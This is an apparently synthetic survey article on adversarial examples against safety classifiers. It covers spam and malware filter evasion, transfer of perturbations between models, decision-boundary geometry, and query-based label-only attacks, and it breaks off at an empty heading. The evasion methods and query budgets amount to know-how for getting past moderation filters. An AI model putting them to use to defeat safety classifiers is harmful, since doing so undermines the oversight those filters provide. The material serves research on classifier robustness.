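# Adversarial examples against safety classifiers: what transfers between models and what does not

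## Safety classifiers, perturbations and what an attacker knows

A safety classifier is a model that scores content against a policy and blocks or flags it when the score passes a threshold. Companies use these classifiers on chatbots, image generators, mailboxes and comment sections. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier misclassifies it, although the correct classification has not changed. Researchers have studied such inputs since 2004, at first against spam filters and later mostly against image classifiers. An alteration made against one model sometimes defeats another, which researchers call transfer. Transfer matters for safety classifiers because an outsider who cannot inspect the deployed model may still have a similar one on which to develop attacks.

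### From a score to a decision

Spam filters are among the oldest moderation filters, and they contain the parts of a newer safety classifier. SpamBayes, for example, splits an email into tokens, mostly words. Each token has a spam score based on how often it appeared in spam and legitimate mail during training, and the program combines these into a score for the whole message. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), SpamBayes then compares the message score with two thresholds and returns "spam", "ham" (legitimate mail) or "unsure".

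For a filter with a single threshold, let g(x) be the score of input x minus the threshold. The filter blocks x when g(x) is zero or more and allows it otherwise. Biggio, Corona and colleagues describe their malware detectors in this form in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013). The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label switches. An input's margin is its distance to the nearest point of that boundary, under a stated measure of distance.

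A filter makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless item and a false negative when it lets a violating item through. Moving the threshold trades one for the other. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) counted both errors on 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, none of them altered by an attacker. Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies word probabilities as if words occurred independently. They derived its threshold from the costs of the two errors. When they set the cost of blocking a legitimate message at ten times that of missing a spam, a message had to be (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate, by the filter's estimate, before the filter blocked it. The filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the required odds rose to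 about 500 to one, and the filter missed 165 spam messages and blocked 1 legitimate one. A miss rate therefore means little without the matching false positive rate, so Biggio and colleagues report misses at a fixed false positive rate of 0.5%.

Safety classifiers differ in what they score. An input filter scores a user's prompt before the main model answers. An output filter scores the answer, either once it is complete or while the main model is still producing it. A guard model is a language model trained to classify the safety of prompts or responses, so it can serve as either kind of filter. Image moderation models score uploaded or generated pictures. Other classifiers score the main model's representation of a text, meaning the internal activations it computes from that text. Some of these are just a weighted sum with a threshold.

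How much an attacker controls the input depends on the type of classifier. An attacker who uploads an image controls every pixel, while one who types a prompt directly controls only the text that an input filter scores. The prompt affects an output filter only through what the main model writes, and an activation classifier only through the main model's internal computation. Most of the exact evidence on transfer comes from image experiments, where the attacker has the most control.

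### What counts as an adversarial example

Let x be an input with correct label y, and let the classifier f label it correctly, so that f(x) = y. A perturbation δ is a change to the input. The altered input x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example within the limit ε when

- f(x′) ≠ y,
- the correct label of x′ is still y, and
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under a stated measure.

Researchers mostly measure changes to images in two ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The two can rank the same changes in opposite order. An image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 under both. An L∞ limit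 of 0.3 would therefore allow only the first change, and an L2 limit of 2 only the second. A claim that a classifier withstands perturbations "up to ε" is therefore incomplete unless the measure is specified.

Neither norm suits text or files. Dalvi and colleagues counted the words a spammer added, and Biggio and colleagues counted the keywords an attacker added to a PDF.

The condition on the correct label is easy to leave out. In *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of attacks on deep learning, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) give a formula for the smallest change that makes the model's output differ from its output on the original, without reference to the correct label. An experiment by Biggio and colleagues illustrates the problem. They altered an image of a "3" until a linear classifier labelled it a "7". In one version they only lowered the classifier's score, and the result looked only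 faintly like a 7. In another they added a term that rewarded resemblance to real 7s, and after 500 steps the image looked like a mixture of the two digits. With further changes in that direction, a person would also read the image as a 7, and the classifier would be right.

For photographs, keeping ε small takes the place of checking that each altered image still shows the same thing. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) notes that imperceptibly small perturbations do not normally change what an image shows. In text, inserting a single "not" can turn a threat into a reassurance, and a filter is then right to let the message pass. Attackers also need to preserve the meaning that serves their purpose. Dalvi and colleagues remark that a spammer will not edit an email so much that it no longer sells the product. A count of successful evasions against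 a text classifier is therefore reliable only if someone has checked that the altered text still breaks the policy.

An ordinary error differs from an adversarial example because it needs no attacker. The 94 spam messages that the naive Bayes filter missed were ordinary errors, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, leaves this sort of inaccuracy out of its taxonomy of attacks. An unfamiliar input is not necessarily adversarial either, since data can drift for reasons unrelated to the filter, whereas an adversary chooses each change for its effect on the filter. When Dalvi and colleagues trained filters on the mailing-list messages and ran them on a different email collection, the filters did only marginally worse than ones trained on that second collection.

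Szegedy and colleagues found a stronger version of this contrast in images. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, the digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations they computed against a particular network had a standard deviation of about 0.06 and reduced that network's accuracy to zero, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

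Poisoning happens while the model is still learning. The 2020 survey describes an attack by Huang and colleagues on SpamBayes, in which the attacker adds messages containing a whole dictionary to the training mail. The retrained filter then assigns a higher spam score to every word in that dictionary and starts blocking legitimate mail. An adversarial example changes only the input to a trained model, and the security literature calls this evasion.

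### Levels of access and the two routes without weights

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. In a targeted attack, Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures of various objects until the image network AlexNet labelled them all as ostriches. For a filter that only allows or blocks, the two kinds of attack have the same aim, as Yuan and colleagues note for binary classifiers generally.

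Knowledge of the target comes in four levels.

| Access | What the attacker has | What this permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The architecture and trained parameters | Computing the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest |
| Scores | A number for each input submitted | Checking whether a small change raised or lowered the score |
| Labels only | "Allowed" or "blocked" for each input submitted | Finding out on which side of the boundary an input lies |
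| None | No answers before the real attempt | Preparing the input on another model |

Researchers commonly call attacks with full knowledge of the model "white-box" and attacks without access to its internals "black-box". NIST groups labels and confidence scores under "query access", but in practice scores are much more useful to an attacker than labels alone, because they show progress towards the decision boundary even when the label stays the same. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to the phrase "zero knowledge" because an attacker always knows the task. Anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and that its developers trained it on pictures of animals. If a moderation filter has a published content policy, an attacker knows at least as much about it.

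An attacker who lacks the target model's weights has two options. One is to query the model repeatedly, adjusting the input after each answer. The other is transfer, in which the attacker makes the perturbation on a source model (many papers say "surrogate") whose weights are available, then submits the finished input to the target model. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the source model that also fool the target model. The denominator varies between studies, and some count inputs that the target model would have misclassified even without the perturbation.

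Biggio and colleagues combined the two routes against detectors of malicious PDF files. They used 500 malicious and 500 benign files, and the detectors counted keywords in each file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal tends to corrupt the file. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector could almost always evade it by adding 5 to 10 keywords. In a second test, the attacker did not know the detector's parameters or training data, and instead trained a source model on 100 other files labeled by the detector. Evasion succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge.

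A footnote in the same paper is more relevant to transfer. Results were similar when the source model was trained on the files' true labels, so the queries contributed little and training on comparable data was enough. However, the conditions favored the attacker, who knew the detector's features and type of algorithm and had files from the same corpus.

### Origins in spam filtering and image recognition

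In early 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter that learned which words helped, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). In the same year, Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows the filter completely. When they let the spammer add up to 20 words per message, the number of spam messages missed by a naive Bayes filter rose from 94 to 481, which was all of them. A filter designed to counter the spammer's exact strategy reduced the misses to 93, but that result assumes that each side knows the other's costs. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, added random common English words to one short spam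 message, making 1,000 variants for each number of added words. At 100 words, SpamBayes classified 943 variants as legitimate and the other 57 as unsure. A second filter, CRM114, caught every variant at every length. This was not a clean test of transfer, because Wittel and Wu had not tuned the words to either filter and had trained the two filters differently, but it was an early sign that success against one filter is a poor guide to success against another.

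Work on neural networks drew wide attention to the subject from 2014, and Biggio and Roli complain that many later authors date the field from then. They credit the PDF paper of 2013 with the first experiment on transfer, at least between models that use the same algorithm on different data. Szegedy and colleagues came across the phenomenon in December 2013 while studying what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer, found changes that people could hardly see, and named the results "adversarial examples". To test transfer, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half, trained one network on each half, and perturbed the test images until the first network got all of them wrong. Most of these perturbations failed to transfer. The second network got 5.9% of the same images wrong, against 2.4% for images with random noise of similar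 size. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations from an average of 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced 2.7%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples too.

An attack may fail because it doesn't suit the detector, even if the detector is vulnerable. Biggio and Roli recount how two security researchers, Šrndić and Laskov, attacked their own PDF malware detector in 2013. The most aggressive strategy they could think of worked on only 0.025% of malicious files, which they attributed to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli argue that the strategy was suited to linear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov later used a gradient attack made for nonlinear classifiers and showed that such detectors were vulnerable. An attack designed with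 knowledge of the defence under test is called an adaptive attack.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the attacks tested within a stated limit. It depends on those attacks, so a better attack can lower it without any change to the model. A certificate is stronger evidence of robustness because it is a proof that no perturbation within the limit changes a given prediction, sometimes with a stated probability of error.

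## The decision boundary and why small changes can cross it

Szegedy and colleagues' noise experiment showed that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. For a linear classifier, a short calculation explains why and gives the exact distance to the boundary.

### The margin of a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. This gives the score g(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. The decision boundary is the flat surface where g(x) = 0. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so it reaches the boundary when w·δ = −g(x).

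Under the L2 norm, a perturbation of a given length moves the score most when it points along w, and it then moves the score by its own length times ‖w‖₂, the L2 norm of the weights. The shortest route to the boundary is therefore perpendicular to it, and the margin is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

Now suppose the attacker may change every input value by up to ε. The best choice is to change each one by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the smallest change per input that reaches the boundary is

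|w·x + b| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Here are two classifiers that both give an input a score of 2:

| | 100 inputs, weights of size 0.1 | 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 norm of w | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 10 | 100 |
| L2 margin | 2 | 2 |
| Equal change per input that reaches the boundary | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Typical score shift if the signs of that change are random | 0.2 | 0.02 |

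A change slightly larger than the one in the fourth row flips the label. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 0.2 is about 51 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and 0.02 is about 5. The L2 margins are equal, but an input whose values are of size 1 has length 10 in the first case and 100 in the second, so the margin is 20% of the input's length in the first case and 2% in the second. Random noise does little harm because its signs mostly cancel. With 10,000 inputs, a random change of 0.02 per input moves the score a hundred times less than the chosen change does, as the last row shows.

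*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al.) argues that if n weights have an average size of m, changing each input by ε can move the score by εmn, which grows with n while ε stays the same. This assumes that the weights do not shrink as fast as the number of inputs grows, so having more inputs does not by itself make a classifier fragile. For example, suppose a classifier has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1, and its label flips when every input changes by 0.2. Copying each input 100 times and dividing the weights by 100 gives a classifier with 10,000 inputs and weights of 0.001. The weights still sum to 10, so the label still flips only when every input changes by 0.2.

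The argument from dimension applies to attackers who can make a great many tiny changes at once, which is easy with pixels and mostly impossible with words. If each input records whether a word is present, a spammer can only change it by a full unit, not by 0.02. Moving the score by 2 then takes 20 words with the smaller classifier and 200 with the larger one, so more inputs make evasion harder here.

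### Neural networks as locally linear classifiers

The boundary of a neural network is not flat, but close to a given input the score behaves almost linearly:

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ.

The gradient ∇g(x) gives how fast the score changes with each input value, so it takes the place of w. The margin is then roughly |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖₂. This estimate is accurate if the gradient barely changes between the input and the boundary.

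The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the nonlinear counterpart of the equal change per input. It perturbs the input by

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and J is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and the whole attack takes one gradient computation. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, the method is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and a step of ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. The same step on all ten MNIST digits gave a neural network an error of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is visible, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits.

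Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and pointed out that designers choose nearly linear components because these are easier to train. Their experiment shows that one straight step is often enough to cross the boundary, but it doesn't establish that a less linear network would be safe.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used the linear approximation to estimate margins. Their algorithm replaces the boundary between the current label and each other label with a flat approximation, moves the input to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attack then multiplies the total change by about 1.02 to push the input clearly across. The length of the change is an upper bound on the margin, because a closer crossing point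 may exist. DeepFool ran more than 30 times faster than Szegedy and colleagues' optimisation method and found slightly smaller perturbations, so the earlier method had slightly overestimated how far images lie from the boundary.

### Boundary directions shared across inputs

With a linear filter, w·δ does not depend on x, so a perturbation that lowers one input's score by 2 lowers every input's score by 2. In the example with 10,000 inputs, a single pattern of changes just over 0.02 would get every blocked input that scores 2 or less past the filter. A neural network's gradient differs from image to image, so there was less reason to expect one pattern to work on many images.

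Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such patterns anyway (*Universal adversarial perturbations*, 2016). *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) reports that a pattern whose norm was limited to 4% of the images' norm changed the labels that leading classifiers of the time gave to roughly 80% of images or more. The patterns also worked to some extent on other networks.

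To find out why, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took many images and recorded the direction perpendicular to the nearest part of the boundary for each. Most of these directions lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have, whereas unrelated directions would have spread over all the dimensions. The boundary near an image of a dog can therefore face partly the same way as the boundary near an image of a lorry, and a perturbation within the shared subspace has a good chance of crossing both. The researchers offered this as a partial explanation and a hypothesis.

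The curvature of the decision boundary may also help explain why small changes can cross it. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) found that the same universal patterns follow directions in which the boundary curves strongly towards the data, so an input reaches it sooner than a flat approximation would predict. The paper reported this for one network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and another trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. The search for these patterns had no term that rewarded curvature. A purely linear account of these networks is therefore incomplete.

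### The argument that vulnerability is unavoidable

In 2018 several groups tried to prove that every classifier is vulnerable to small perturbations. Their proofs use concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, which means that almost every point is close to any region that holds half the probability.

The Gaussian distribution is the simplest case. A point whose d coordinates are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution typically lies about √d from the origin. If a region holds half the probability, whatever its shape, then at least 97.7% of all points lie in it or within a distance of 2 from it, for every d. With d = 10,000, a typical point is 100 from the origin, so a distance of 2 is small by comparison.

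Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, applied this to images with three premises:

1. Every image comes from a generator, a function that turns a point drawn from a d-dimensional Gaussian (the latent vector) into pixels.
2. The generator is smooth. In the simplest version, moving the latent vector by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t, for some constant L.
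3. No label covers more than half of the images.

Take the latent vectors that the classifier does not label "cat". They hold at least half the probability, so almost every latent vector labelled "cat" is a short distance from one of them. Because the generator is smooth, the two images are close as well. It follows that the share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of size η or less is at least

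1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L the bound is 83%. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average norm is at least √(d − 1). If L is 1, a change of 2L is about 20% of that norm at d = 100 and 2% at d = 10,000. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works or how it was trained. It treats each label separately, so if an image filter blocks a minority of images, the bound applies to the blocked class, which is the one an attacker wants an image to leave.

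Their theorem on transfer adds a second classifier. Suppose the two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, and the first assigns no label to more than a share ½ − δ of them. The region that neither classifier labels "cat" then holds at least half the probability, and the same argument applies to it. A single perturbation of size η or less changes both classifiers' labels with a probability of at least the expression above minus 2δ. If each classifier is wrong on 1% of images, they disagree on at most 2%, and the guarantee at η = 2L falls only from 83% to 79%.

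The theorem shows that shared perturbations exist, but the perturbation an attacker finds by crossing a source model's boundary may not be one of them. The theorem therefore doesn't predict either the low or the higher transfer rates that Szegedy and colleagues measured on MNIST, though it is compatible with both.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, started from the classifier's errors rather than from an assumption about a generator. They created a task of telling apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, with the same centre. The correct label depends only on the distance from the centre, so it is never ambiguous. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet when they searched along the inner sphere, they found misclassified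 points at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They then proved that this follows from the geometry. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a cap around one pole. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a cap that holds even 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator. With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the average distance is at most about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below 2 in a million. On this task, a classifier can therefore become much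 more robust only by making far fewer ordinary errors.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked directly with pixels. An image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. They considered a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube's volume, and they wrote U for the highest density of that class, where U = 1 means that its images are spread evenly over the cube. A random image from the class is misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

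1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

This version of the formula includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). If U is 1 and ε is 1, the probability is over 99%, even though ε is small compared with the distance of 55 between opposite corners of a cube with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The guarantee is much weaker under the L∞ norm, where the formula gives a negative number at ε = 0.02 and so guarantees nothing.

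### Do the premises hold for real images?

Fawzi and colleagues' theorem covers any way of sorting images into classes, including a person's. If its premises held with a large d and a small L, tiny changes would also alter how people classify most pictures, and in everyday experience they do not. Fawzi and colleagues also count every change of label, even when the new label is correct. For a perfect classifier, the nearby image would really belong to another class and would not be an adversarial example.

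Fawzi and colleagues accept this reasoning and conclude that if human vision resists small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space. They also caution that human resistance is an assumption and that their theorem limits the norm of a change, not its visibility. The objection therefore counts against the claim that tiny perturbations must defeat every classifier, but it doesn't show which premise is false.

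Fawzi and colleagues tested their bound using a trained generator with 100-dimensional latent vectors. On photographs of house numbers, the bound implies that a change of 36% of the image norm is enough to change the label for at least 25% of images. For the networks they tested, changes of 0.4% to 1.4% were enough. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 10%, but one standard network needed only 0.02%, and a version trained on adversarial examples needed 0.2%. These networks were between about 25 and 500 times more fragile than the theorem requires. The bound may be loose, since Fawzi and colleagues consider their estimate of the generator's smoothness conservative, but as it stands it explains little of the weakness they measured. It also doesn't rule out that human vision is robust to imperceptible changes, because a change of 10% or 36% can be easy to see.

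Gilmer and colleagues found an exception to their result on spheres. They built a simpler network that squares its internal values, which makes its boundary an ellipsoid and allowed them to check for errors exactly. With unlimited training data, the network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, but its boundary was wrong in more than half of the 500 directions and adversarial examples existed. Because this network was quadratic, the result also weakens the claim that excessive linearity causes adversarial examples. High dimension allowed a flawed boundary to pass an ordinary accuracy test, though it did not make the task impossible.

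*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another construction that separates the spheres robustly. It also explains why the common method of copying the label of the nearest training example tends to misclassify points on the outer sphere. Two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, while a point on the outer sphere and one on the inner sphere are about 1.64 apart, so an outer point's nearest training example tends to be on the inner sphere.

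For handwritten digits, geometry doesn't force errors to be as close to typical inputs as it does for spheres. MNIST images vary mostly along a few directions, whereas a sphere extends equally in all of them. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contained 1% of MNIST images and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a random image. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had an average distance of only 1.3 to its nearest error, so geometry would have allowed its errors to be about five times as far away.

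**Spread-out classes.** Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee depends on U, and they doubted that U stays small for real images. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the images of one class fill only a tiny part of the cube. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its images in a very small volume. This is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its surface. If a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions loses an outer layer 0.01 thick, less than 0.005% of its volume remains. The inputs that a classifier labels safely must lie inside such a shrunken region. Concentration alone is not sufficient, since the classes must also lie far enough apart.

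Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volumes for photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. Each class occupied at most about exp(−λn) of the cube, with average values of λ between 0.80 and 2.91 depending on the dataset and resolution. The guarantee is informative only if the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds roughly λ/π, which is at least 0.25 for these averages. A change of that size can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle. Most successful attacks in the same study needed a change of between 0.000001 and 0.0001. The volume estimates are rough, because each class contained at most a few thousand original pictures and the rest were altered copies, but the gap is so wide that moderate errors would not close it. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated concentration from samples of real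 datasets and similarly concluded that it cannot be the only reason why existing classifiers are vulnerable.

Shafahi and colleagues studied the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST images, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, much like the copied inputs in the linear example. They proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if the limit ε is scaled to the larger image. Ordinary training still produced far more fragile classifiers on the enlarged digits, which they attributed to the training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, which they attributed to the greater complexity of the images. They concluded that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's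 strength and the measure of distance.

Real photographs gain detail as resolution rises, unlike images enlarged by copying pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore shrank large images to sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 and trained 192 networks on them, some with defences. They then compared the most robust network at each size. As resolution rose, the mean squared change that fooled 90% of correctly classified images fell about sixfold for food pictures and more than twentyfold for AI-generated ones. They describe this as adversarial examples becoming easier to make.

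However, the trend depends on how distance is measured. The larger images have 39 times as many values, and the L2 distance for the food results rises from about 2.0 to 5.2. Enlarging the images by copying pixels would have raised it to about 12. The total distance to the boundary therefore grew more slowly than the images did, and the change per pixel became smaller and harder to see.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether adversarial examples result from geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks. Some theorists have pursued the last possibility. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites proofs that adversarial examples exist for trained two-layer networks. If network design or training is responsible, a robust image classifier may be possible even though current methods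 do not find it.

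## What yes-or-no answers reveal about a decision boundary

An attacker with label-only access gets at most one bit of information from each answer. A few bits are enough to find a point on the decision boundary, but finding a small change that moves a given input across it usually takes thousands.

### One line against many directions

Suppose an attacker has one blocked input and one allowed input. The label must switch somewhere on the straight line between them. Querying the midpoint shows which half contains a switch, and each further query halves the remaining interval. After 10 queries the interval is 1/1,024 of its original length, and after 20 it is about a millionth. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on how many values each input has, because the search stays on the line.

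The crossing point may still be far from the blocked input, since the line may meet the boundary at a shallow angle. To find a nearer crossing, the attacker needs the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which has one component for each of the input's n values. The signs of these components can form 2ⁿ possible patterns. In the worst case, each yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of the patterns that remain, so learning every sign takes at least n queries. A CIFAR-10 image would require at least 3,072 queries, and a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels at least 150,528.

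A rough direction costs less. The attacker starts from a point on the boundary, tries B small random changes, and averages them, counting a change as positive if the classifier allows the result and negative if it blocks it. On a flat boundary, the cosine of the angle between this average and the true direction is about

√(r/(1 + r)), where r = 2B/(πn).

A cosine of 1 would be a perfect estimate. With 100 queries, the cosine is about 0.62 for 100 input values, 0.14 for 3,072 and 0.02 for 150,528. Keeping it at 0.5 takes about one query for every two input values. The queries also have to stay close to the boundary. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out that the label typically changes only there, so small changes elsewhere reveal almost nothing.

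### Lowd and Meek's bounds for linear filters

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries an attacker needs to get past a filter cheaply. Their attacker starts with one blocked and one allowed message and has an ideal message xᵃ, such as the email that sells the product best. Every departure from it has a price:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The attacker wants the cheapest message that the filter allows. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers learnable, for this purpose, if some method always finds such a message with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. A weaker version accepts any allowed message that costs at most k times the minimum. Neither version requires the attacker to reconstruct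 the whole boundary.

For a linear classifier with continuous features, an attacker can provably evade detection at a cost within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, for any ε above zero. The lowest-cost change alters only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. If the score must fall by 2, changing a feature that lowers it by 3 per unit at a cost of 2 per unit costs 1.33 in total, while changing one that lowers it by 1 per unit at a cost of 1 per unit costs 2. The attacker can compare the features' weights by running one line search per feature. If each search takes 10 queries, halving the interval each time, 1,000 features take roughly 10,000 queries.

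Words are harder to probe because an email either contains a word or does not. A word with a small weight affects the decision only if the other words bring the message very close to the threshold. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether such a message exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Even so, if every word change counts equally, an attacker can find an allowed message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using polynomially many queries and without learning which words matter.

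The experiments used two linear spam filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. Both filters had thresholds strict enough to block 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated attacker could change words from a given list and ran 1,000 attacks on each combination of filter and list.

| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
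| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 English words | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 English words | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

The shorter list cut the median number of queries by a factor of 10 or more and added only 2 to 11 words to the disguise. More than half of the disguises used at most 17% more words than the minimum. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the decision. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyze and expected that a spammer who knew the field could use far fewer queries.

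### Classifiers with a convex region

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers for which at least one region, blocked or allowed, is convex. Both regions are convex for a linear classifier. An anomaly detector that allows everything inside a sphere has a convex allowed region.

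If the blocked region is convex and the cost is the weighted sum above, one round of queries can show whether any evasion exists at or below a given cost. All changes that have the same cost form a diamond around the attacker's ideal input. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, each of which changes only one feature. If the classifier blocks every corner, convexity means that it also blocks everything inside the diamond, so any evasion must have a higher cost. If it allows a corner, the attacker has found an evasion at that cost. The attacker can repeat this test to narrow down the minimum cost, halving the range of possible values each round.

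Nelson and colleagues also mixed this with deeper searches along single lines, which reduced the worst-case number of queries. For 1,000 features and 10 halvings, their bound is about 18,000 queries. They proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features. When only the allowed region is convex, the number of queries their method needs grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. That counts as efficient in theory, but for 1,000 features it means on the order of 10¹⁵ queries.

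The measure of cost matters even more. Under the L2 norm, the changes of equal cost form a ball, and no small set of corners encloses a ball tightly. For a convex blocked region, a guarantee of coming within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum takes at least

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For a factor of 2, this is about 1.3 million queries at D = 100 and 7 × 10⁴⁸ at D = 784, the size of an MNIST digit. A linear classifier escapes this bound because a line search per feature reveals its weights, and the weights give the shortest route. The exponential cost comes from having to rule out a dent anywhere in an unknown curved surface, so it protects a classifier only against attackers who insist on a near-minimal change.

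Nelson and colleagues doubted that attackers could easily use their algorithms. Their theory assumes the attacker can query any combination of feature values, but a real query has to be a valid email, and a spammer may not know how the filter turns emails into features. The theory also assumes that the classifier doesn't change and answers consistently. Both papers left open how well such searches work against a filter that its operator keeps retraining.

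### Query counts for image classifiers

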